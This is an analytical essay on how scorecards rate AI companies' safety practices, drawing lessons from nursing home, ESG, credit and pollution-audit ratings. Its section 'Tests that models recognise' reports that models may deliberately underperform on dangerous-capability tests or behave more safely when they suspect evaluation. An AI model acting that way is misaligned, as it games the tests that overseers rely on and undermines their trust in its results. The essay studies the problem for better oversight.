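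Uneven reporting can reverse a ranking. If 4% of residents in one nursing home have a serious fall and the home reports half of them, its published rate is 2%. A better home, where 3% fall and staff report every case, looks worse. In 2025, the inspector general of the US health department found that homes had failed to report 43% of serious falls that led to a hospital stay, and that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report them. Poor record-keeping may explain many of the unreported falls, but the rating gave homes no reason to improve their records.

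CMS had more success with staffing. Homes used to report their staff numbers for the two weeks before their annual inspection. From 2016 they had to submit daily figures from payroll records, and CMS began using these in the ratings in 2018. Jordan Rau (2018), writing for Kaiser Health News and the *New York Times*, found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, by an average of 12%. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable*, used the payroll data to show that staffing rose around inspections and fell at weekends.

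Payroll records are harder to inflate because homes keep them for another purpose, and a false entry would conflict with what employees were paid. AI companies also have such records. If a company says it spent six weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities, its computer usage logs and invoices from outside testers should show roughly when the testing happened and how much was done. These records would show if a claimed test never took place, though they wouldn't prove that the tests were good.

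### Disclosure and conduct in ESG ratings

ESG ratings raise the same question for companies that mostly choose what to disclose. *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2022) compared the American companies held by 147 ESG funds with those held by 2,428 other funds between 2010 and 2018. To allow for differences between investment firms, it compared funds that the same firm ran in the same year. The companies in the ESG funds had worse records of complying with labour and environmental law. They were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions but emitted more per dollar of revenue.

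Raghunandan and Rajgopal trace this partly to the scores that fund managers use. Companies that voluntarily disclosed more got higher ESG scores, but the scores had no clear relationship with companies' legal violations or actual emissions. The study shows that a rater who relies on disclosure can reward it for years without noticing that conduct is no better. It doesn't show that companies published more in order to raise their scores, and legal records contain only what regulators discovered.

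### The case for rewarding disclosure anyway

One reply is that disclosure is valuable in itself, because nobody can check a claim that a company never made. For example, outsiders could see that Grok 4 had passed the thresholds in xAI's draft framework only because xAI had published it. A company that had never promised to share its test results would have attracted less criticism for keeping them private. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability, and regard that exposure as part of the commitments' purpose.

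Publication can also change conduct directly. Since 2010, US law has required publicly traded mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen et al., 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines that the law didn't affect. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, even though the same records were already on a government website.

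But those records came from inspections and legally required accident reports, so a mine owner couldn't improve them by writing better. An AI company's statement that it "takes insider threats seriously" is too vague to check. Scorers can make disclosure more useful by rewarding statements specific enough to be proved false, such as the date of the last security test and who carried it out. For companies to make such statements, the points would have to outweigh the risk of a fine under California's law.

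### Raters with an interest in the result

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and later ranked that framework third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes. They also publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check G42's scores against its competitors'. Nothing they have published suggests they scored G42 leniently.

The arrangement could raise G42's score even if every grader is fair. Someone who helps write a framework and knows the 65 criteria will probably cover topics that other writers miss. The higher score is deserved if the advice led G42 to adopt better practices, but if the advice mainly helped G42 describe its practices in terms that SaferAI rewards, G42 gained an advantage that other companies didn't have. A rater could avoid this problem by offering every company the same advice, or by asking an outside group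 to score any framework that the rater's staff helped write.

Commercial ties have biased ratings elsewhere. In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (2024), Xuanbo Li, Yun Lou and Liandong Zhang found that after the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rating business, those businesses began giving higher scores to their new owners' existing paying clients. These scores also predicted later ESG news less well. SaferAI's tie to G42 is much smaller, and whether G42 paid for the help isn't public.

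Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that came with its February 2026 policy. Anthropic sets the goals, grades itself on them, and publishes the results in a log.

| Goal | What Anthropic reported by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build a strong automated system for attacking its own safeguards | Completed early. The system equalled or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons |
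| Prototype extreme security practices | "Broadly achieved", after moving the deadline from May to September. The prototype did not focus on physical security |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Fulfilled by a document that Anthropic considers sufficient |
| Uphold the document that sets out how its models should behave | Retired in its current form. Some of the testing was less extensive than planned |

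The first result is the most convincing because Anthropic had said in advance what the system had to outperform and reports the number of comparisons. Whether a goal was "broadly achieved" depends on which parts of it the grader considers essential. Another grader might have marked a security prototype without physical security as half finished.

Anthropic is also unusually frank in the log. It didn't have to report the missed deadline or the reduced testing, and a scorer who deducted points for such admissions would encourage companies to leave them out. All full-time employees can read an unredacted version of the roadmap, so many people could notice a false entry. Williams and Freund still say Anthropic is "grading its own homework", although they think the roadmap makes the company's progress easier to judge. They note that Anthropic calls the goals non-binding but says missing them would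 reflect poorly on the company. If a scorecard awarded points for the share of goals completed, a company could get full marks by setting easy ones.

### Tests that models recognise

Scorers can rely less on companies' descriptions by testing the models directly, as several items in the AI Safety Index already do. But a test result is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it if it measures dangerous abilities, or may act more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would.

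The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests models before their release. According to its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic looked for this effect by examining the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong writer cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect. A model might behave better because it thinks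 someone is watching, or more recklessly because it thinks the situation isn't real.

This could make a scorecard misleading. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it doesn't, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Its score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5%. Model B refuses 88% either way. Model A scores 5.5 points higher, although it refuses a smaller share of harmful requests from real users.

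Unlike a company that writes misleading documents, the developer of model A may have done nothing dishonest. This makes the problem harder to deter, because a penalty for false statements has no effect on a company that believes its own results. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects the distortion to become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. Scorers could compare test results with samples of real use, but only the company holds those samples, so someone outside the company would again need access.

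### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially. Its other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

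Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove material in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are stronger than those for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on a report that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review but didn't, and it removed nothing.

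The first assessment under the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence about which experts might disagree.

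Access still revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's public statements had left out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but "about two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI research at two years of progress in one.

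In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if a report concerned a model OpenAI was about to release.

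Even without a veto, a company may influence assessors who need its permission to continue. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat depended on companies in a similar way, because the factories they audited chose and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment, found that these auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit for particulates, when 59% were.

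The researchers then assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. METR's staff differ from those auditors in many ways. For example, they publish under their organisation's name. But the experiment supports paying AI assessors from a common fund and letting someone other than the company choose them.

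### Points for checked claims

A scorecard could give full points only for claims that an independent assessor had confirmed. This would be most useful for security, where companies have good reasons to keep details private. An assessor could examine a company's programme for detecting insider threats and publish only whether it existed and worked, which would tell a thief very little.

Scorers would have to decide how much credit to give unchecked claims. Suppose company A makes ten claims, of which assessors have confirmed four, and company B makes six, all confirmed. A wins by ten to six if every claim earns a point, but loses by six to four if only confirmed claims count. If an unchecked claim earns a fraction u of a point, A gets 4 + 6u, so B leads as long as u is less than one third. A small amount of credit for unchecked claims would still give companies some reward for disclosure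 and a strong reason to let assessors check their claims.

The company shouldn't choose which claims to submit, since it would naturally pick the ones it was sure of. Scorers could instead draw them at random and deduct points for false ones. Suppose a claim is worth 10 points and assessors check one claim in five. If a company loses only the 10 points when they catch a false claim, each false claim still earns 8 points on average. To reduce that to zero, scorers must deduct D further points, where

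0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × D

so D is 40. Such a large penalty is hard on honest companies when assessors make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 5% of true claims, a true claim loses half a point on average, but the unlucky company goes from plus 10 to minus 40. It would need a way to appeal before the scorer published the result.

Present arrangements fall well short of this. Assessors choose questions with the company rather than with a scorecard's publisher, and most of the companies on the scorecards have no embedded assessors. A rule that counted only checked claims would give those companies almost no credit, even if some would have welcomed an assessor had one been available. Comparing the results would also be difficult. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make this hard.

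Scorers could begin with a few factual items that any competent assessor would judge the same way, such as whether a promised test took place before a model's release. They would also need a rule for redactions. If they gave points only when the assessor published all the evidence, METR's first report would have earned Anthropic very few. A more practical rule would accept a redacted finding if the assessor confirmed that the redactions didn't change its meaning and the scorecard marked it as a conclusion that readers can't check.

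## Publishing, hiding and revising the rules

A company can use a published scoring rule to improve or to game its score. Hiding the rule makes both harder, but then a company with a bad score can't show that the scorers made a mistake. In 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index's team sent 13 companies their draft scores. Wan and colleagues report that companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 19 of the 100 items, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. If the items had been secret, the companies wouldn't have known which facts were missing.

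Published rules also shape what companies write. The team added example answers in 2025, and IBM copied the format of almost every one. IBM's answers contained real information, including a cost of about $10 million to build its model. Only one other company disclosed such a figure. But the same examples could help another company make a thin answer look complete.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

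*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured how much accuracy a scoring rule loses when people can see it. The study's 1,557 participants, all smartphone owners in Nairobi, installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders, who use such data to decide who gets a loan.

The researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours did. In the researchers' model, changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person ½cd², where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. If a rule pays b per action, the person does best by choosing d = b/c.

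They then built two rules for guessing a person's income. The standard rule relied on whatever had matched income best before payments began. The robust rule allowed for the changes the payments would cause.

| Behaviour | Difficulty of changing it (c) | Standard rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
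| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Outgoing calls | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Under the standard rule, a typical person who wants to look rich should send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035). Under the robust rule, the deduction for outgoing texts justifies sending only about 3 fewer. The robust rule keeps most of the reward for calls, which are harder to change.

Finally, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones like someone with a particular characteristic, such as high income or high intelligence. Some people saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator. In the income challenge, the formula rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. People who saw only the offer made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts, while those who saw the formula made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. Each of these estimates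 is too uncertain to be strong evidence on its own. Across all the challenges, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people could see the formula, and 39% when they couldn't.

The next table shows the typical error in the payments, across all the characteristics.

| Rule | Hidden | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased the error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule and publishing it increased the error by only 9%. The robust rule's advantage when published was statistically significant across all the challenges but not for income alone. Even without gaming, both rules predicted income poorly, because phone use explained only about 3% of the differences between people.

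The experiment suggests that scorers can publish their rules without losing much if they first consider how easily companies could fake each item. Scorers can't measure this by paying AI companies to fake items one at a time, but they could ask people to estimate it. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), asked 177 people, including academics and research assistants, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The predictors underestimated how hard the behaviours were to change, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured values. People who have written safety frameworks could probably identify the scorecard items that are easiest to fake.

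Publishing the rules can also lead companies to do useful work, a benefit the experiment couldn't measure. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so every response to the formula was wasted effort. But an AI company that learns a scorecard rewards outside testing can arrange some. If it has to guess what the scorers want, it may put its effort into the wrong thing, as many of the Kenyans did.

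### What credit scoring discloses

Credit scoring in the United States is partly open. FICO, the company behind the main credit score, tells borrowers that payment history determines about 35% of the score and amounts owed about 30%, but it keeps the exact formula secret. Lenders must also tell applicants they reject the main reasons for the decision. Borrowers can therefore learn what to improve, but they can't calculate how much each step would change their score.

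Secrecy can fail suddenly, and the scorer may not notice in time. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months. Once he had worked out the rule, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

A score can also become less accurate without anyone faking it. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. Investors saw a few facts about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score. As lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly set interest rates using those facts alone. As in Keys and colleagues' account of the 620 cut-off, lenders had less reason to find out anything else, such as the borrower's job security or upcoming expenses (University of Michigan, *Subprime mortgage crisis*).

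A statistical model based on the early loans then predicted too few defaults among the later ones. According to the 2009 version of the paper, it did so for borrowers about whom such unreported facts mattered most, including those with low credit scores or little documentation. Suppose half the borrowers with a certain score have secure jobs and default 5% of the time, while the other half have insecure jobs and default 15% of the time. A lender that checks, and turns away everyone with an insecure job, has a default rate of 5%. If it stops checking, the rate rises to 10%, although the borrowers' scores are the same as before. (House prices may explain part of the failure, since borrowers with small deposits are more likely to default when prices stop rising.)

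Something similar could happen with safety frameworks. If only companies with strong safety teams wrote detailed frameworks, a scorer could reasonably treat one as evidence of a strong team. When every company writes one for the scorecard, it becomes weaker evidence, even if every word is true. Hiding the weights wouldn't prevent this, because companies only need to know which documents the scorers read. Scorers therefore have to check from time to time whether an item still indicates what they think it does, and change it if it doesn't.

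Frequent revision can make a rule less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a scorer who repeatedly refits a rule to people's latest behaviour, like the naive scorer in Frankel and Kartik's example. After about four rounds, the rule was nearly as accurate as the robust one, but further rounds made it worse. When the target was intelligence, the rule eventually became less accurate than before any revision.

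### Why transparency scores fell in 2025

The average score in the Transparency Index rose in 2024, then fell from 58 to 41 in 2025. The team had rewritten most of the scorecard between those two editions. Of the 100 items in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and 9 were unchanged. The team made some items harder and others easier.

| Subject | Before | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
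| What the model can do | Any clear description of several abilities, even an incomplete one | A list of the abilities the company specifically aimed for in the later stages of training |
| Whether outsiders can repeat a test | No clear standard | The company must publish the code and the prompts |
| Energy used in training | The amount | The amount, or a statement that the company doesn't know it and the name of the supplier that does |

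A company could meet the old wording on abilities with a description as vague as "text generation". Seven of the thirteen companies met the new wording. Only AI21 Labs and IBM met the new standard for repeating tests of what a model can do. The revised energy item is easier to meet for companies that rent their computing power.

The team also scored a different set of companies. Nine of the fourteen from 2024 returned, five left and four were new. The 17-point fall can be roughly broken down using Wan and colleagues' figures.

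| Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Four new companies, with an average score of 21.5 | About −8.5 |
| Departure of five companies that had scored above average | About −3 |
| Lower scores for the nine returning companies | About −6 |

So roughly two-thirds of the fall came from the change in which companies were scored. The average for the returning companies also combines large gains and large losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

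Some companies stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2025, neither company disclosed these details. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the team scored one of its open-weight models in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, so Mistral lost the point for releasing the weights. Mistral also stopped submitting its own report, so the team wrote one from public information. Reports the team wrote scored about half as much as those companies wrote, partly because a company can include facts it has never published.

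The scores can't show how much of the 6-point fall among returning companies came from harder items and how much from greater secrecy. Only nine items were the same in both years, which is too few to judge a company's overall openness.

### Smaller revisions

When SaferAI limited its evidence to safety frameworks, a company that had described a good practice only in a research paper could lose credit without changing what it did. It could regain the credit by adding the practice to its framework. This would also commit the company to continuing the practice, even though it might look like gaming.

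Even the two items that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added to its current harms domain in 2026 could have affected a grade. Suppose reviewers gave all nine items in the domain equal weight, and OpenAI scored one full letter grade lower on the two new items than on the other seven. The new items would then lower its domain grade by 2/9 of a point and its overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.037 points. That is slightly more than the 0.03-point fall that made OpenAI lose its C+. FLI could find out whether the new items caused that fall by asking reviewers for a second grade that excludes those items.

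### Changing old scores

Some scorers also change results they published years ago. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared copies of past ESG scores downloaded at different times from Refinitiv, a large ratings provider. Liang (2021), in *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"*, reports that Refinitiv lowered 87% of the scores in their sample between September 2018 and September 2020. Refinitiv often made such changes without announcing them. Two further downloads, made six weeks apart in early 2021, also differed, according to slides by Berg.

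Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found that companies with higher ESG scores had better stock returns in the rewritten data, but they found no such relationship in the original data. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten data might conclude that buying highly rated companies had been profitable. But nobody could have followed that strategy at the time, because the ratings were different.

Refinitiv may have had a good reason for some of the changes. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) explains that Refinitiv revised its scoring method in 2020, and applying one method to every year makes the years easier to compare. The problem is that Refinitiv replaced the old scores with the new ones.

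Scorers of AI companies could create the same problem. Suppose a company has a serious accident in 2026, and a scorer then lowers its 2025 score because the accident revealed weaknesses that already existed. The new score may be fairer. But a researcher who later tests whether low scores predict accidents will find that they do, partly because the scorer already knew about the accident.

### When good results raise the bar

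Scorers usually raise a standard when many companies meet it, because an item that every company passes no longer distinguishes between them. Companies that expect this have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the classic example, Soviet factory managers avoided exceeding their production targets because planners would set higher ones the next year. Bevan and Hood described the same incentive for British hospital managers in their study of star ratings.

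Suppose each point above the bar is worth $1 million to a company in the year it earns it, and costs $600,000. With a fixed bar, an extra point brings a profit of $400,000. Now suppose the scorer raises next year's bar by half of any improvement. The extra point then costs the company $500,000 of next year's reward, so it loses $100,000 overall and does better to hold back. In general, if a share r of an improvement goes into next year's bar and a point costs a share c of its value, the extra work pays only when

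1 − r > c

The effect is much weaker when many companies share a bar. If the bar depends on the average score of thirteen companies, one company's extra point raises that average by only 1/13 of a point. The company loses about $40,000 of next year's reward and still makes a profit of about $360,000. If the bar depends on the best company's score instead, only the leader has a reason to hold back. The leader may still welcome a higher bar, because it is also harder for competitors to meet.

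There is no well-documented case of an AI company limiting its safety work or disclosures for this reason. IBM's 31-point gain in a year when the Transparency Index became stricter suggests the ratchet effect is weak so far. But companies didn't know in 2024 how the team would change the items, so they could hardly have planned around the changes. The effect would be more likely if scorers made their criteria stricter by a predictable amount every year.

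### How to revise a scorecard

The simplest remedy for the ratchet effect is to base increases in standards on something other than how well companies have done. For example, a scorer could require stronger protection against theft when models become more dangerous, and say in advance which abilities would trigger the change. A company then gains nothing by holding back to keep future standards low.

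Fixed review dates also help. In the example above, a company facing an annual ratchet holds back every year. If the scorer kept the bar fixed for three years and then reset it according to the third year's results, the company would earn the extra point in the first two years and hold back only in the third. Companies would also have time to complete projects that take longer than a year. But a scorecard can become outdated in three years. For instance, the Transparency Index's original 2023 items didn't cover the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. A scorer could introduce new items between reviews and publish the results for a year before counting them.

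Scorers can show how much of a change in scores comes from a new rule by applying both the old and new rules for one cycle. Scoring nine returning companies on 91 old items would have added 819 scores to the 1,300 the Index's team already had to produce. Choosing 30 of the old items at random would have reduced the extra scores to 270. AI can also do some of the searching. In 2025, the team built an AI agent that found relevant information people had missed on an average of 13 items per company, but missed information they had found on 8. People still had to check its findings, because some of the material only appeared relevant. Companies might also refuse to answer questions about items that no longer count, so scoring under both rules works best for information that is already public.

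Dated versions take little work to maintain. The scorer keeps every old score and the rule behind it, and publishes any correction beside the original with a date and a reason. This would have prevented the confusion over Refinitiv's data. But when the items have changed, readers can't tell from dated versions alone whether a company has improved, so they don't replace scoring under both the old and new rules.

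Unannounced checks let a scorer publish its items and still surprise companies. A scorer could publish 100 items and score a random 25 each year. A company that prepared for only 25 could then expect to do badly. But chance would also affect the scores of honest companies. A company that met 60 of the 100 items would score 60% on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between many companies in the Index. Scoring all 100 items would be more accurate, and the scorer could limit the surprise to random checks of individual claims, as suggested earlier for outside assessors.

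## Whether scores have changed what AI companies do

A company that changes its safety policy after a bad score may have done so for other reasons. Researchers who study older ratings can partly separate the effect of a score from other causes by comparing hundreds of firms. There are too few AI companies for that, but studies of older ratings suggest what kind of response to look for.

### What older ratings lead one to expect

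*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined environmental ratings from KLD, an American agency that helped investors avoid irresponsible companies. KLD expanded its coverage in the early 2000s, so many firms received a rating they hadn't asked for. Chatterji and Toffel tracked the toxic emissions of several hundred firms and found that those with poor ratings improved more than the rest, especially if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain, as firms in heavily regulated industries did.

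Good ratings may make companies do worse, not better. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which favourable ratings led firms to perform worse.

A low score can also improve by chance. A firm that scores very badly has usually had some bad luck as well as bad practices, so it will tend to score better next time even if nobody tells it the result. Studies of ratings therefore need a comparison group, which AI scorecards rarely have.

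ESG ratings seem to affect conduct less. In *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel followed American companies before and after their ratings changed. Of five major ratings, only MSCI's helped to explain which shares ESG funds held. FaithInvest, a group for religious investors, summarised the study's figures for nearly 4,000 companies and more than 4,500 rating changes between 2013 and 2020. After two years, ESG funds owned on average 13.1% less of a downgraded company and 17.1% more of an upgraded one. But companies didn't change how much they invested, and they adjusted their ESG practices only in governance.

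MSCI's ratings affected where investors put their money but had little effect on how companies behaved. Nobody has shown that AI scorecards affect investment. If AI companies behave like the firms in these studies, those with poor scores will probably make the cheapest improvements, mostly to policies and governance, and those with the best scores may make less effort.

### The rise in transparency in 2024

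The largest recorded response to an AI scorecard came between October 2023 and May 2024, when the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 items and the same standard for each point as in 2023. But the research team had searched for public information itself in 2023, whereas in 2024 it asked 19 companies to submit their own reports, and 14 agreed.

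On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 items. If all of that information earned points, the average score without it would have been about 41, 4 points above the 2023 figure. Most of the rise therefore came from facts that companies published in reports written for the Index. They might have released some of these facts anyway, but probably not so many within six months. The remaining few points may reflect public information that the 2023 search had missed, or the different set of companies taking part.

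Some of the new information was easy to give. Several companies earned points by saying that they used no human labour to create training data. Others revealed how much computing power they had used, which is more sensitive. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index: What Changed in 6 Months?*, Iyer (2024) reported for Tech Policy Press that the average score on computing power rose from 17% to 51%, while the score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. The researchers attributed that fall to legal risk, since training data can contain copyrighted or illegal material.

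The gains didn't last. In 2025 the average for computing power fell back to 26%, although Wan and colleagues had left most of those items largely unchanged. Some of the fall came from scoring different companies, but AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies submitting reports also fell from 14 to 7, although the team had approached more companies. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. Another said that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, but the three highest scorers that year, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

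Six companies appeared in all three editions.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

(The 2025 paper also gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta, 43 and 28, but these don't fit the average it reports for all companies.)

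This is close to what one would expect from Chatterji and Toffel's study. The two companies with the worst scores in 2023 gained the most by 2024 and kept most of their gains, while the two with the best scores gained little and then fell below where they had started. But low scorers also had more easy points left to earn, and the harder items in 2025 lowered most scores. Hugging Face was an exception. It had also scored well in 2023, but it led the 2024 edition with a different model and different partners.

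A comparison with newly scored developers suggests that a bad score wasn't the main cause of the rise. The six developers that the Index scored for the first time in 2024 had no earlier score to be embarrassed by, yet they averaged about 58, almost exactly the same as the eight returning ones. Both groups were invited to fill in a report and then had weeks of discussion with the scorers. But the newcomers may have started preparing when they saw their competitors' results in 2023. Later research on KLD's ratings found that unrated manufacturers also reduced their toxic emissions as the agency rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries.

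Wan and colleagues say that the 2025 Index led some companies to disclose security measures. At the end of 2024, eleven of the sixteen companies with White House commitments had published nothing on how they secured model weights. In the 2025 Index, eight of thirteen companies earned the point for disclosing their measures against theft, including Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for not disclosing other information. The two figures cover different companies and standards, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The disclosures also don't show that any company strengthened its defences.

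### Why the largest companies finish in the middle

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. In 2025 the Index scored five Forum members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. If the companies had been ranked at random, the chance of all five falling between the top three and the bottom three would have been less than 2%.

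If Wan and colleagues are right that these companies mainly want to avoid a very low score, the benefit V in the basic model rises steeply at low scores and then flattens. A company would then do only enough to avoid an embarrassing score.

The companies' own explanations partly support this. Anthropic declined to disclose information on 27 of the 100 items, saying it was proprietary. Google acknowledged that it didn't disclose information on 30 items, and Amazon on 33. These refusals account for about half the points that each company missed. The drawbacks of disclosure could therefore explain about half of each company's missing points, even if the companies valued a high score. For the other half, the companies either gave inadequate answers or had nothing to report, as one would expect if they placed little value on extra points.

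The five could also have similar scores because they are all large, are often in court, compete with each other, and can afford staff to write usage policies. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Meta also answered quite differently from the rest, matching each of the other four on fewer than 70 of the 100 items.

The three-year record fits the theory less well. A company that mainly wanted to avoid a low score should react when its score drops, but by 2025 Meta's score had halved and Mistral's had fallen by two-thirds. Both may respond in the next edition. They may also not mind a low score, or may think a bad result on transparency harms them less than revealing how they train their models.

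### Who answers the survey

FLI's survey exists only for its AI Safety Index, so a company that fills it in is responding to the scorecard. It may do so to earn credit, to correct the reviewers' impressions, or for other reasons.

Participation has grown since the first edition in 2024, when companies showed little or no interest, according to the Institute's chair, Max Tegmark. xAI was an early exception and answered every survey before 2026. In December 2025, Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time, out of eight that the Institute graded. In the summer of 2026, five of nine companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. Since xAI had dropped out, at least one of these five was not among the five announced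 in December 2025.

Tegmark told Axios that the companies' participation "shows that they care", but it shows only that they were willing to spend some staff time on 35 questions, most of which they could have seen in earlier editions. They may already have written many of the answers, because they were also preparing for legal duties in Europe and California that cover some of the same subjects.

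The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 finished in the top five places. Completing it adds only about 0.07 points by itself, too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that do more safety work probably have more to say about it. But Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01 points, so the survey may well have decided which of them came fifth.

xAI's decision not to answer is harder to explain. The drop from fourth place to seventh can't have caused it, because the Institute published that result afterwards. xAI had received a D in the winter edition, and a poor grade might have discouraged it from cooperating. It might equally have had nobody available to fill in the form. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

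The grades give little evidence that poor ratings lead companies to improve. Five companies got a D or D- in the winter edition. By the summer, Meta had risen to a D+, Alibaba Cloud had stayed at a D-, and the other three had fallen. The panel and the items had changed slightly, so small changes in grade mean little, but if poor ratings had a strong effect, more than one of the five should have risen.

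### Policies that followed a bad score

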